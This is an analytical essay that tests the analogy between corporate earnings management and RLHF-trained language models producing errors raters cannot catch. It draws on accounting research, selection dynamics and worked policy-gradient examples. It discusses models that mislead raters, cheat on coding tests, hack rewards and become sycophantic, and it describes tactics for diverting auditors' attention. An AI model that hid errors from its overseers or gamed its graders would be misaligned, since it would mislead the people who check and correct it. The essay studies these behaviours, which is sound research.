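# Limits of the earnings-management analogy for misleading by trained AI policies

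## What the analogy claims

Earnings management is the use of accounting discretion or business decisions to make a company's reported profit look different from its underlying performance. Only some of it breaks accounting rules. Managers who overstate profit tend to do it in figures that auditors find hard to check. Similarly, researchers have found that after developers train a language model on human approval, the people judging its answers can miss more of its mistakes. The analogy claims that the model, like the manager, has some grasp of where the checking is weak. That claim depends on several separate conditions, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

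AI researchers often borrow from the study of human conduct. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economics of employees and incentives to AI systems and the scores used to train them. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, apply criminology to models that cheat on coding tests. They state that the theories serve as sources of hypotheses and imply nothing about what a model feels. An analogy used this way takes little effort and is often useful, but problems start when it is also treated as the explanation.

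### The accounts

An accrual is the part of reported profit that is not yet cash, and it often rests on an estimate. Suppose a firm has sold goods for 100 on credit. At the end of the year no customer has paid, and judging from experience, a few probably never will. The firm counts the 100 as revenue and subtracts what it expects to lose. Leaving aside what the goods cost, a manager who expects to lose 5 reports a profit of 95 from these sales, and a manager who expects to lose 2 reports 98. Profit differs by 3 even though the customers and the cash are the same in both cases.

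The difference does not last. If customers fail to pay 5, the firm that expected to lose 2 must record a further loss of 3 the next year, and both versions total 95 over the two years. Dechow and Schrand (2004) point out in *Earnings Quality* that managing accruals changes only the timing of profit and need not violate accounting rules.

Whether the choice of 2 is earnings management depends on why the manager made it. Dechow and Schrand quote the two standard definitions, and both depend on purpose. Schipper's, from 1989, requires an intent to obtain private gain. Healy and Wahlen's, from 1999, requires that managers use their judgment to mislead stakeholders or to influence contracts that depend on the reported numbers. A manager who sincerely expected to lose 2 has made a forecasting error, and even unbiased forecasts contain errors.

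An audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts. *AS 2501*, the standard on estimates from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives auditors three ways to test a figure like the expected loss. They can examine the method, data and assumptions behind it, or calculate their own figure and compare the two. They can also wait and look at what happened after the year ended, such as which customers paid.

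An auditor can establish that the sales took place, that the arithmetic is right, and that the firm lost 4 in each 100 over the past few years, but usually cannot establish that an estimate of 2 is wrong. The standard allows the auditor's own expectation to be a range, provided that it contains only reasonable outcomes and is supported by evidence. If the range runs from 2 to 5, both managers pass. Later events count only so far as they reflect conditions at the end of the year, so a fire at a customer's warehouse in February does not show whether the December estimate was fair. None of this evidence shows which number the manager believed. The best clue is a pattern, and the standard requires auditors to consider whether the company's estimates, taken together, show bias.

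Auditors also do less than they could. In the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), the regulator's staff warn that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Among firms that audit smaller companies, a common failing was to test an assumption only by questioning the company and redoing its calculations.

Here, a hard-to-audit account is a reported figure that rests on judgment or private information, so an auditor cannot easily show it to be wrong. Expected losses on customer debts fit this definition, but the amount a firm owes its suppliers mostly does not. Dechow and Schrand accordingly rate the room for discretion as high for expected losses and low for amounts owed to suppliers.

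### The training

A policy is a trained AI system seen as a rule that, for each input, assigns a probability to each possible output. A language model is a policy whose outputs are texts. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and then adjust it in later stages called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes training on human judgments in post-training.

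*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters judge a collection of the policy's outputs. Having people judge every output during training would cost too much, so developers build a second system, the reward model, to imitate the raters' verdicts. The policy then produces outputs, the reward model gives each a score, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The score is called the reward, and whatever produces it is the grader, which may be a rater, a reward model or an automatic test.

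Correctness, a rater's approval and the reward in training are therefore three different things, as one of Wen and colleagues' experiments illustrates. They trained a model to write programs. In a pilot study, their raters had judged a program by writing two or three simple tests for it, so the researchers imitated them by using the two simplest tests for each problem as the grader. A program was truly correct only if it passed every test, an average of 34. A program that passes the two simple tests but fails a harder one gets the same reward as a flawless program. Its flaw is a hidden error for a rater who tries only simple cases, because the rater cannot find it with the time and information available. A program that fails the rater's first test has a visible error.

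The match with the accounts is imperfect here. Writing 2 instead of 5 raises reported profit, so the manager gains from the misstatement. But the flawed program scores no higher than the correct one, because the two simple tests do not distinguish them. The resemblance to the manager is closer if raters are swayed by rhetoric, since a slick argument for a wrong answer may then score higher than a clumsy argument for the right one.

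### The mapping and what it may carry

| In the firm | In training |
|---|---|
| Manager | Policy |
| Auditor | Rater |
| Pay | Reward |
| Hard-to-audit account | Output that the rater cannot check |
| Firm | Model |

Some of these pairs fit worse than they look. An auditor can object to a figure but does not set the manager's pay, whereas in training on human approval, the rater's verdict, or an imitation of it, is the policy's reward. A manager is also separate from the firm. Managers come and go, and the firm has customers and cash regardless of what anyone reports about them. But "policy" and "model" are two descriptions of the same system, and the closest thing that system has to an underlying business is the correctness of its outputs.

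People who use the analogy may want it to support any of four inferences, and each asks more of it than the one before:

1. Errors lie where checking is weak.
2. Optimization put them there.
3. The policy represents the checker.
4. The policy will respond to tighter checking as a manager would.

The first claim, the concentration pattern, is only about where errors occur. It holds that a larger share of errors lies where checking is weak than where it is strong. This can happen without anyone or anything steering errors there, because problems that are hard to check are often hard to solve, and people correct the mistakes they can see. The same is true of financial accounts. Dechow and Schrand note that firms in growing industries typically carry large accruals, which are likely to contain estimation errors even when managers follow the rules and do not intend to mislead anyone.

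Showing that optimization caused the errors requires a comparison with the same model before training. Wen and colleagues made this comparison and found that, among programming problems the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after.

Wang and Huang offer a theory of why optimization might have such effects. The designer cares about each aspect of quality with weight w, but the evaluation covers only some aspects and gives each of those a weight r. The system behaves as if it valued a covered aspect at λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one at (1 − λ)w, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour. For example, two aspects might matter equally to the designer, with only one covered by the evaluation. If w and r are 1, λ is one half, and quality in each aspect grows with the square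 root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 80% of its effort into the covered aspect and 20% into the other, whereas the designer would want an even split.

Wang and Huang require only that the system's behaviour fits the formula, "as if" it were maximizing something, not that it literally does so. Their model can therefore support the claim about optimization while leaving open what happens inside the system. It is also a theory of neglect, in which less effort goes into whatever nobody measures. That describes a good deal of sloppy output, but it less naturally describes a manager who has thought hard about the bad debts and then recorded the figure 2.

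The remaining two inferences are about the policy itself. A manager has beliefs about the auditor and acts on them. A policy might have something comparable, or training might have made hidden errors more common because they were rewarded, without anything in the policy that represents the grader. The term used here for the second possibility is "selection without representation". It is a problem for Wang and Huang's proposal to estimate λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. If nothing in the policy registers whether anyone is checking, it will behave the same in both conditions. On the most natural reading of the proposal, the estimate will then be near zero even though training made hidden errors more common.

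The difference matters most for predicting the response to stricter checking. A manager who hears that the auditors will go through customer debts line by line can move the overstatement into another account before they arrive. Displacement is this kind of move, from a place where checking has tightened to one where it has not. The announcement alone should not affect a policy formed only by selection, because such a policy has no way to react to it. The policy changes when someone retrains it with a stricter grader, and errors may well move then too.

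Ozer and Nti tested something close to an announcement. They gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, and in half of the 600 runs they told the model that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The effect on cheating was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. This is weak evidence against a manager-like response, partly because two of the five models never cheated, so their cheating could not fall.

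### What "represents the checker" means

From here on, "represented intent" means an internal state of the policy that represents the grader or rater and guides the output, so that changing the state changes the output. This definition concerns only what the state does, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the policy is conscious.

The definition relies on *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), which gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing; the system can use that information; using it enables behaviour towards the thing that still works when circumstances change slightly; and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which represents the streets for someone who navigates by it but would not for someone who could only mop up milk with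 it. None of the conditions requires awareness, and Yetman's paradigm cases, such as the cognitive map, are subconscious.

The causal condition matters most. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside a model that differs according to whether the prompt mentions an expert reviewer or a hurried one. The pattern carries information about the rater, but the model may not use it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, argues that information in a brain that never reaches the rest of the system has no role in behaviour and may not count as a representation. To test whether the model uses the pattern, the researchers would have to keep the prompt fixed, switch the pattern from "expert" to "hurried", and see whether hidden errors increase. The change in output has to make sense given what the pattern supposedly represents. If the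 output turns to gibberish, the researchers have broken something and learned little about whether the model uses information about the rater.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival definition that looks only at behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good to the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to collect it. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect. The test works well on managers, since one can guarantee the bonus at an expected loss of 5 and see whether anyone still insists on 2.

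When incentives change, either a trained policy or its training process may adapt. Suppose raters begin to approve a plain "I don't know" as readily as a confident answer. A policy that represents approval might switch as soon as its input includes this fact. A policy without such a representation would change only if developers resumed training under the new rule. In that second case, the confident answers came from the training process, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to the policy's intention. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals, but only for an agent that is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour solely to gain utility. A language model should not be assumed to meet these conditions.

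Developers' intentions add to the confusion. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour in their experiments unintended, meaning that the developers did not set out to produce it. This leaves open whether the policy intended to mislead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition, under which accidental misleading is not deception, and applies it to design by counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason an algorithm has its structure. This rule is sensible for holding developers to account, but it cannot show whether a policy contains any representation of its raters.

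### Where the two sides may differ

Three differences look large enough to block some of the inferences. One is that a chief financial officer can consciously model the auditors, for example by remembering which accounts they sampled last year and planning around them. Under the definition above, researchers can look for a functional counterpart in a policy without settling whether the policy is conscious. They do have to look for it, because hidden errors alone do not establish that it exists.

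The manager and the policy also differ in how incentives affect them. A manager can read the bonus contract and work out what extra profit is worth. In the standard training procedure, the policy's input doesn't include the reward, which changes the policy's weights only after the output is finished. A model may still have learned roughly what raters like from human writing in its training data, but experiments are needed to determine whether that knowledge guides its output.

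Accounting researchers compare thousands of firms whose managers differ in pay, scruples and circumstances, so they can test whether managers with more to gain misstate more. A study of a single model may have thousands of outputs, but they all come from one set of weights with one training history. Counting each output as if it came from a different manager would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

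## How managers choose where to misstate

A manager who wants to report more profit than the business has earned must choose which figure to change. In the simplest model of that choice, the manager compares the gain from reaching a profit target, G, with the expected penalty, dP, where d is the chance of detection and P is the penalty for misstatement. Misstating a figure benefits the manager only when d is below G/P. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the chance of detection must be below 20%.

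Extra profit from any account helps equally to reach the target, but the chance of detection differs between accounts. Suppose auditors would catch an unrecorded supplier's bill 60% of the time, a low estimate of warranty costs 15% of the time, and a low estimate of bad debts 5% of the time. If each misstatement brings a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 50 when caught, hiding the bill is worth 10 − 30, or −20, on average. Lowering the warranty estimate is worth 2.5 and lowering the bad-debt estimate is worth 7.5, so the manager lowers the bad-debt estimate. If many managers reason like this, misstatements gather in hard-to-audit accounts, which produces the concentration pattern.

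The limit depends on what the manager loses if the misstatement is detected. If the manager must also hand back the gain, the limit falls from 20% to 10/60, or about 17%. Often the loss is much smaller. Yim (2013), in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*, points out that the intention behind borderline misreporting is hard to prove. Auditors usually just require a correction before the accounts are published, and the company rarely suffers anything worse. If the manager loses only the gain, an estimate that auditors would correct 60% of the time still offers an expected gain of 4.

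Yim's model helps explain why managers don't overstate without limit. Insisting on a correction can cost the auditor weeks of argument and risk losing the client. But if the auditor lets the misstatement pass, it is exposed to liability, which Yim assumes grows with the square of the misstatement. The auditor insists whenever the expected liability is at least as large as the cost of insisting. The company doesn't know that cost, so it can only estimate how likely a correction is.

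For example, suppose the liability equals the square of the misstatement and the auditor's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. An overstatement of 3 then has a 9% chance of being corrected, one of 6 has a 36% chance and one of 9 has an 81% chance. The average overstatement remaining after the audit is 2.7, 3.8 and 1.7 respectively, so the company does better with 6 than with 9.

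Anyone who chooses this way needs to know what the target is worth, which accounts the auditors can check, and roughly how far the auditors will push. Yim assumes this knowledge in the model. Whether real managers have and use it is an empirical question.

### Bonuses with a floor and a cap

Sometimes a contract spells out the gain. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, studied bonus plans at large American industrial companies; the paper became a journal article in 1985. A typical plan set a floor for profit and allowed the company to pay out a percentage of anything above it. Standard Oil of California, for example, could set aside 2% of the amount by which its 1980 income exceeded 6% of its capital investment. Some plans also had a cap, beyond which further profit added nothing. Healy simplifies by treating the bonus as the pay of a single manager:

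bonus = p × min{C, max{E − L, 0}}

Here E is reported profit, L is the floor, C is the largest amount above the floor that counts, and p is the percentage paid out.

Healy showed that whether a manager with such a bonus gains by reporting more or less profit depends on where the company's profit falls relative to the plan's limits. Earlier researchers had assumed that the manager always wants to report more. Suppose the plan pays 10% of profit between 100 and 150. The manager can move up to 10 of profit between this year and next, and expects next year's profit to be 120 before any such move.

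| Profit this year before any move | Best report | Bonus this year | Bonus next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 0 | 3 |
| 105 | 95 | 0 | 3 |
| 120 | 130 | 3 | 1 |
| 170 | 160 | 5 | 3 |

When profit is 70, the bonus is out of reach, so the manager reports even less and saves the profit for later, a practice known as taking a bath. At 105, the company has cleared the floor, but the manager still does better by reporting less. Raising reported profit to 115 would bring a bonus of 1.5 now and 1 next year, for a total of 2.5 instead of the 3 from reporting less. At 120, the two bonuses total 4 either way, but the manager moves profit into this year because money now is worth more than uncertain money later. At 170, the last 20 of profit is above the cap and adds nothing to this year's bonus, so the manager loses nothing by deferring 10 of it.

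Healy tested the theory on 1,527 company-years from 94 companies between 1930 and 1980. Plans with a cap covered 447 of those company-years. Outsiders cannot see which accruals a manager chose, so Healy used total accruals as a stand-in, a crude version of the statistical estimates that accounting researchers still use. Under plans with a floor and no cap, accruals averaged −3.7% of total assets in years when profit ended below the floor and −1.6% in other years. Accruals tend to be negative because they include depreciation. The share of years with negative accruals hardly differed, however, at 62% and 64%. The results were clearer for plans with both a floor and a cap, where negative accruals were significantly more common when profit was below the floor or above the cap than when it was in between.

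Part of this pattern could come from the way Healy sorted the data. He put a year in the below-the-floor group if reported profit was low, and reported profit already includes accruals. A company with a large, unavoidable write-off would therefore fall into that group and also show negative accruals, whatever its manager intended.

Healy's better test compared companies that had similar cash flows, with and without a cap in their bonus plans. Capped companies had lower accruals than uncapped ones in nine out of ten groups when they had passed the cap, and higher accruals in nine out of ten when they were still below it. Optimism among managers would not produce this reversal, because an optimist overestimates profit both above and below the cap. Companies that adopt caps may still differ in some other way, and Healy had only weak evidence that they do not.

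Managers also seem to have preferred some ways of misstating earnings to others. Healy found no sign that they switched accounting methods, such as the method of depreciation, in the direction their bonus plans rewarded. This is probably because companies rarely reverse such a switch the following year, whereas they can speed up or delay recording a sale whenever it suits them.

### What auditors saw

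Bonus data show that managers respond to what they stand to gain, but not whether they think about who is checking. In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) approached this question by asking 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to recall clients they believed had been trying to manage earnings. The auditors described 515 attempts, including what the client tried and whether the auditor required an adjustment.

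How managers misstate depends on how precise the relevant accounting standard is. A precise standard might require a company to record a lease as debt if the lease covers at least 75% of the equipment's useful life. A manager who wants to keep the debt off the books can then negotiate a lease that covers 74%. An imprecise standard, such as one for bad debts, requires only a reasonable judgment, so the manager can argue for the favourable figure without designing a transaction around the rule.

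Nelson and colleagues found that managers were more likely to attempt earnings management with structured transactions when standards were precise, and with unstructured ones when standards were imprecise. Auditors were also less likely to make the client adjust these attempts. In both cases the auditor's position is weak, because the client in the lease example has obeyed the letter of the rule, and no rule on bad debts is precise enough for the auditor to win the argument.

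Auditors required an adjustment in 44% of the 515 cases, according to Yim's summary of the study. In another 21% they accepted that the client had shown it followed accounting rules, and in 17% they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. They let the remaining 18% pass for other reasons, usually because the amount was too small to matter.

Auditors were tougher when the amount was material or the client was small. They were also more likely to correct attempts to raise the current year's profit than attempts to lower it, yet managers tried to raise it more often. Managers who cared only about getting past the audit would have tried to lower it more often. The pattern fits a calculation in which a large enough gain can justify a higher risk of correction.

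The data have two limitations. The sample omits the most successful attempts, which the auditors never noticed. The auditors also had to infer what their clients intended, which is easy to get wrong. Yim describes a case where the facts support two readings. The PCAOB fined Ernst & Young $2 million over its audits of Medicis Pharmaceutical because the auditors had not properly evaluated the amount Medicis set aside for returned products. Yim treats the case as an example of companies storing profit in good years to use in bad ones. Medicis replied that independent reviews had found no improper effort to inflate earnings, and that the corrected accounts showed more profit over the whole period.

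Even if the auditors judged intent correctly, managers' tendency to attempt misstatements where checking is weak does not prove that they reasoned about the auditor. A finance department that repeated whatever the auditors accepted last year, and dropped whatever they rejected, would gradually come to misstate the same accounts. That would be a human version of selection without representation, although it is hard to believe that people who meet their auditors every year learn nothing about them.

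Some tactics would be hard to arrive at by drift. The thesis *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* uses the term "audit management" for a client's strategic use of techniques to keep auditors from discovering earnings management. One such technique is to plant a distracting error elsewhere in the accounts, which requires some idea of how the auditor's attention works. The thesis's experiment tested auditors, so it does not estimate how often managers try this.

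### What executives said

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed another 20 in depth. Of the surveyed executives, 78% said they would give up some economic value in exchange for smoother earnings.

One question was which steps a company might take within the accounting rules if it was about to miss its profit target near the end of a quarter. Some of the options were real actions, which change the business itself, while others changed only the accounts.

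| Step | Type | Executives who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | Real | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, at a small cost in value | Real | 55.3% |
| Record revenue now, if either quarter would be justified | Accounting | 40.4% |
| Give customers incentives to buy this quarter | Real | 39.1% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | Accounting | 27.9% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | Accounting | 21.3% |
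| Sell investments or assets to record a gain | Real | 20.2% |
| Buy back shares | Real | 12.4% |
| Change accounting assumptions | Accounting | 7.9% |

The last row does not fit the analogy well. It covers assumptions about allowances and pensions, including the low bad-debt estimate, which is the textbook example of misstatement in a hard-to-audit account. Fewer than one in twelve executives said their company might alter these assumptions.

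Some of the executives' reasons for preferring real actions show that they think explicitly about what auditors and regulators can object to. A CFO explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting policies but cannot readily challenge real decisions made in the ordinary course of business. Another executive feared that a regulator might later call even an appropriate accounting choice manipulation. These accounts come from individual interviews, so they cannot establish how many executives think the same way.

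Managers also use real actions, so they are not only looking for places where errors stay hidden. When a company cuts its research budget to reach a target, the accounts report the cut accurately, and an auditor can see it but has no grounds to object. The business may have fewer products to sell in five years as a result. A hidden error in a model's answer is a poor counterpart to this behaviour, because nothing in the accounts is wrong.

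Graham and colleagues tested executives' willingness to give up value to meet analysts' forecasts by asking about a hypothetical project that would return 16% at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. On average, executives put the chance of taking the project at 80% if earnings would still exactly match the forecast, and at 59% if the project would make the company miss it by ten cents a share.

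Bonuses seem to have mattered less to these executives than Healy's theory might suggest. Only 40.1% agreed that meeting earnings benchmarks helps employees earn bonuses, while 86.3% said it builds credibility with the capital market and 77.4% said it helps the management's external reputation. Several CFOs explained that the profit needed for a bonus is often higher than the analysts' forecast, so meeting the forecast does not guarantee the bonus. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." The gain that managers weigh may therefore come mostly from their careers and the share price.

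These answers may be unreliable, because about one in ten of the executives approached responded and what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. The survey took place after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when few executives would have wanted to admit to adjusting an estimate. Tougher rules may have pushed some executives from accruals to real actions, but executives may just have found real actions easier to admit to. Many did not think they were doing anything wrong. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees believed that every company would or should take such steps if these stayed within the rules and the sacrifice was not too large.

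### When the first misstatement is optimism

*Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) complicates the picture so far, in which the manager looks deliberate, if not always dishonest. It studies 49 companies that were the subject of enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1996 and 2003.

Both researchers read every release. They classed a case as fraud if the SEC described the main motive as personal gain, through insider trading or higher pay, and made at least one executive give up the proceeds. Thirteen of the 49 cases qualified. These criteria track what American courts require in a securities fraud case, where the evidence must support a "strong inference" of intent to deceive. Schrand and Zechman called the other 36 cases misreporting. In 26, the main motive was to meet a target, such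 as an internal budget or a Wall Street forecast, and in six it was to lift the share price before raising money.

Schrand and Zechman say explicitly that the misstatements alleged in all 49 cases were intentional, including those by the three quarters of managers in the misreporting group. The classification depends on motive and legal proof, so a manager who knowingly reports expected losses of 5 as 2 to satisfy Wall Street, but takes nothing for themselves, belongs in that group.

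They argue that the first misstatement in the misreporting cases may have been a sincere judgment that proved too optimistic, or a small, deliberate overstatement. A manager who overstated deliberately may have expected next year's profit to cover it, or may not have expected anyone to notice. When the expected profit did not come, the manager had to either admit the overstatement or enlarge it.

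The second option gets harder to sustain because the overstatement has to grow each year. Suppose the earlier firm, which reported a profit of 98 instead of 95, sells 100 on credit every year and never collects 5 of it. In the second year it must also absorb the 3 in losses it left out of the first, which lowers its profit to 92, so reporting 98 again takes an overstatement of 6. Lowering the bad-debt estimate can't cover all of this, because even an expected loss of zero adds only 5. The manager has to find the rest in another account, perhaps one that auditors can check more easily. By the third year, the overstatement needed is 9.

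The cases grew in roughly this way. The median misstatement rose by 18% from the first year to the second and by another 26% from the second to the third, although few cases lasted that long. CFOs told Graham and colleagues that they hoped growth would cover the reversals, but acknowledged that small decisions can build up into large write-offs if the company keeps deteriorating.

Schrand and Zechman tested whether these managers had been unusually optimistic or merely unlucky by pairing each of the 36 companies with one of similar size in the same industry that had faced no enforcement action. With the misstatements removed, income in the first year of misstatement fell by a median of 38% at the misreporting companies and 31% at their counterparts. The declines were similar, so worse luck does not explain the overstatements. They also found no clear differences in how closely boards and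 large shareholders monitored the two groups, though their measures of monitoring were crude.

These comparisons do not distinguish optimism from deceit, since a manager who knowingly hid a decline would produce the same figures. Hiring is better evidence, because a manager who privately expected the business to shrink would have had little reason to keep hiring. In the year before the misstatements began, staff numbers grew by a median of 28% at the misreporting companies and 11% at the matched ones. In the first year of misstatement, 28% of the misreporting companies cut staff, compared with 40% of the matched companies.

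Other signs of overconfidence were mixed. The accused executives had smaller bonuses than their counterparts. Some theories associate smaller bonuses with moderate overconfidence, and they also gave the executives less to gain from cheating. But the accused executives did not differ reliably in education, age or gender, and they had spent less time at their companies, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Schrand and Zechman found a link between overconfidence and enforcement in two larger samples, although these included misreporting as well as fraud.

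The 13 fraud cases more often involved fictitious revenue, whereas the misreporting companies tended to record real revenue too early. The frauds also more often spread across several accounts. Managers in the fraud cases kept misstating even after their companies' underlying performance had begun to improve, when managers betting on a recovery should have stopped.

All of this evidence comes from companies that the SEC pursued. A growing misstatement is easier to discover than a stable one, so an enforcement sample will contain too many slippery-slope cases. It will miss optimists whose forecasts came true, and will tend to miss managers who did the calculation well, chose an account where detection was unlikely and stopped in time. The figure of one quarter therefore describes 49 enforcement cases under a legal test, and is not a reliable estimate of the share of deliberate misstatement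 among managers in general.

### How deliberate the manager is

Honest optimism can by itself concentrate overstatement in figures that are hard to audit. Optimism doesn't affect how a manager records a supplier's bill, but it can inflate estimates of how many customers will pay or how much of its value goodwill, the premium paid for an acquired business, has kept. Such estimates rest on forecasts, which auditors struggle to check. Anyone who uses the analogy with managers to infer intent from a model's errors in places that raters cannot check is assuming more about managers than the accounting evidence supports.

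Ward and colleagues' test of intention would distinguish the two kinds of manager, because only the optimist would still write 2 if meeting the target were guaranteed. Researchers cannot run that test on past accounts, so they rely on indirect evidence such as hiring or the effect of a bonus cap.

The contrast between managers who mislead deliberately and policies that mislead without intending to is weakest at the first misstatement, when the manager may believe the figure. It is much stronger a year later, when the customers have failed to pay and the manager knows the estimate was wrong. To report 98 again, the manager has to decide to cover up the error.

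## How training can hide errors without a plan

Training can fill a policy's output with hidden errors without any decision to hide them, even if the policy has no representation of the rater. A question with three possible answers can show how.

### The update rule

Suppose a policy chooses among three answers. It gives the correct answer with probability 0.5, a visibly wrong answer with probability 0.3 and a covertly wrong answer with probability 0.2. "Covertly wrong" here means only that the rater cannot find the error. Raters approve the correct answer 90% of the time and the covertly wrong one 80% of the time. They also approve the visibly wrong one 20% of the time because they are sometimes careless. Training uses these approval rates as the reward.

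A language model calculates its probabilities from scores called logits. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit z and divides it by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising one logit makes that answer more likely and all the others less likely. Policy-gradient training, the usual family of methods for this stage, moves each logit in proportion to how much the move would increase the average reward r̄. A small rise in z_i increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and reduces every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the rule:

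change in z_i = step size × p_i (r_i − r̄)

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same expression for players learning a game. In the example, the average reward is 0.67. With a step size of 1, the first moves are as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Approval | Approval minus average | Logit move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.23 | +0.115 |
| Visibly wrong | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.47 | −0.141 |
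| Covertly wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.13 | +0.026 |

The logit of the covertly wrong answer rises because 0.8 is more than 0.67. The calculation includes no prediction about the rater and no information about why raters approve of an answer.

After this one step, the probabilities are 0.546, 0.254 and 0.200. The covertly wrong answer is no more common than before, because the logit of the correct answer rose faster. But visible errors have become rarer, so the hidden share of all errors has risen from 40% to 44%.

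In real training, the approval rates are not known in advance. Training instead makes each sampled answer more or less likely according to how its score compares with a baseline, and over many samples these adjustments average out to the rule above. The rule includes the factor p_i because the policy produces some answers more often than others, and an answer it never produces is never adjusted in this way.

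The policy-gradient rule closely resembles the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection in biology. In that equation, each type's share of a population changes by that share times the difference between the type's fitness and the average fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) works out the connection. The policy-gradient rule updates logits while the replicator equation updates the shares directly, so the two follow different paths, but neither depends on the types having any information about fitness.

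### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to stop the policy from drifting too far from where it started. The usual penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

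new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Setting β to 0.25 weakens the penalty, so training can change the probabilities more. The correct answer's weight is now 0.5 × exp(3.6), or 18.3, while the visibly wrong answer's is 0.7 and the covertly wrong answer's is 4.9. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of about 0.77 for the correct answer, 0.03 for the visibly wrong one and 0.21 for the covertly wrong one.

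| Penalty weight β | Correct | Visibly wrong | Covertly wrong | Hidden share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 10% | 22% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 3% | 21% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 0.05% | 13% | 99.6% |

At 0.25, the policy's total error has fallen from 50% to 23%, but 88% of its remaining errors are now hidden, which is the concentration pattern. Someone who saw only those errors might conclude that the policy had learned where raters don't look.

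Natural selection would produce the same numbers. A common version of the replicator equation with separate generations multiplies each type's share by the exponential of its fitness, then rescales the shares. If fitness is approval, four generations multiply each share by exp(4 × reward), or exp(reward / 0.25), before rescaling.

The pattern does not have to be permanent. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients and no penalty, a softmax policy's reward approaches the highest possible value, and the shortfall after t steps is at most proportional to 1/t. Here the correct answer has the highest reward, so both kinds of error would eventually disappear, provided the policy can produce the correct answer.

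### Pruning and adding

On a question the policy can never answer correctly, suppose its answers start out as 60% visible errors and 40% hidden errors, with the same approval rates as before. The average reward is 0.44, and the first update changes the logit for visible errors by −0.144 and the logit for hidden errors by +0.144. With a penalty weight of 0.25, hidden errors rise to 88% of all answers. Average approval rises from 44% to 73%, although every answer is still wrong.

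The hidden share of errors is 88% for both questions, but training has done different things to them. Per 100 answers:

| | Visible errors | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Question the policy can answer, before | 30 | 20 |
| Question the policy can answer, after | 3 | 21 |
| Question beyond the policy, before | 60 | 40 |
| Question beyond the policy, after | 12 | 88 |

Training mostly removed visible errors on the question the policy can answer, leaving the hidden ones in place, but it added 48 hidden errors on the question beyond the policy's ability. Hidden errors make up the same share of all errors on both questions because each started with two hidden errors for every three visible ones, and training multiplied that ratio by exp(0.6/0.25), or about 11. Correct answers do not affect the ratio. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the hidden share of errors whether training removed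 visible errors or added hidden ones, and has to count hidden errors per question before and after training.

Pooling the two kinds of question makes the difference even harder to see. If the questions are split evenly between them, accuracy rises from 25% to 38% and approval from 56% to 79%, while hidden errors rise from 30 to 54 per 100 answers. A developer who tracked only accuracy and approval would see both improve. Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison avoided part of this problem because it covered only problems that the model failed both times.

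Whether training makes hidden errors more common depends on how highly the policy's other answers are rewarded. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but it proves a condition that applies to any behaviour. A behaviour becomes more common at the penalised optimum exactly when answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward / β), under the starting policy, than answers that don't, where β is the penalty weight. When β is 0.25, this average is 24.5 for covertly wrong answers. Other answers average 23.7 on the question the policy can answer, so hidden errors barely grow there. They average only 2.2 on the question beyond its ability, so hidden errors grow much more.

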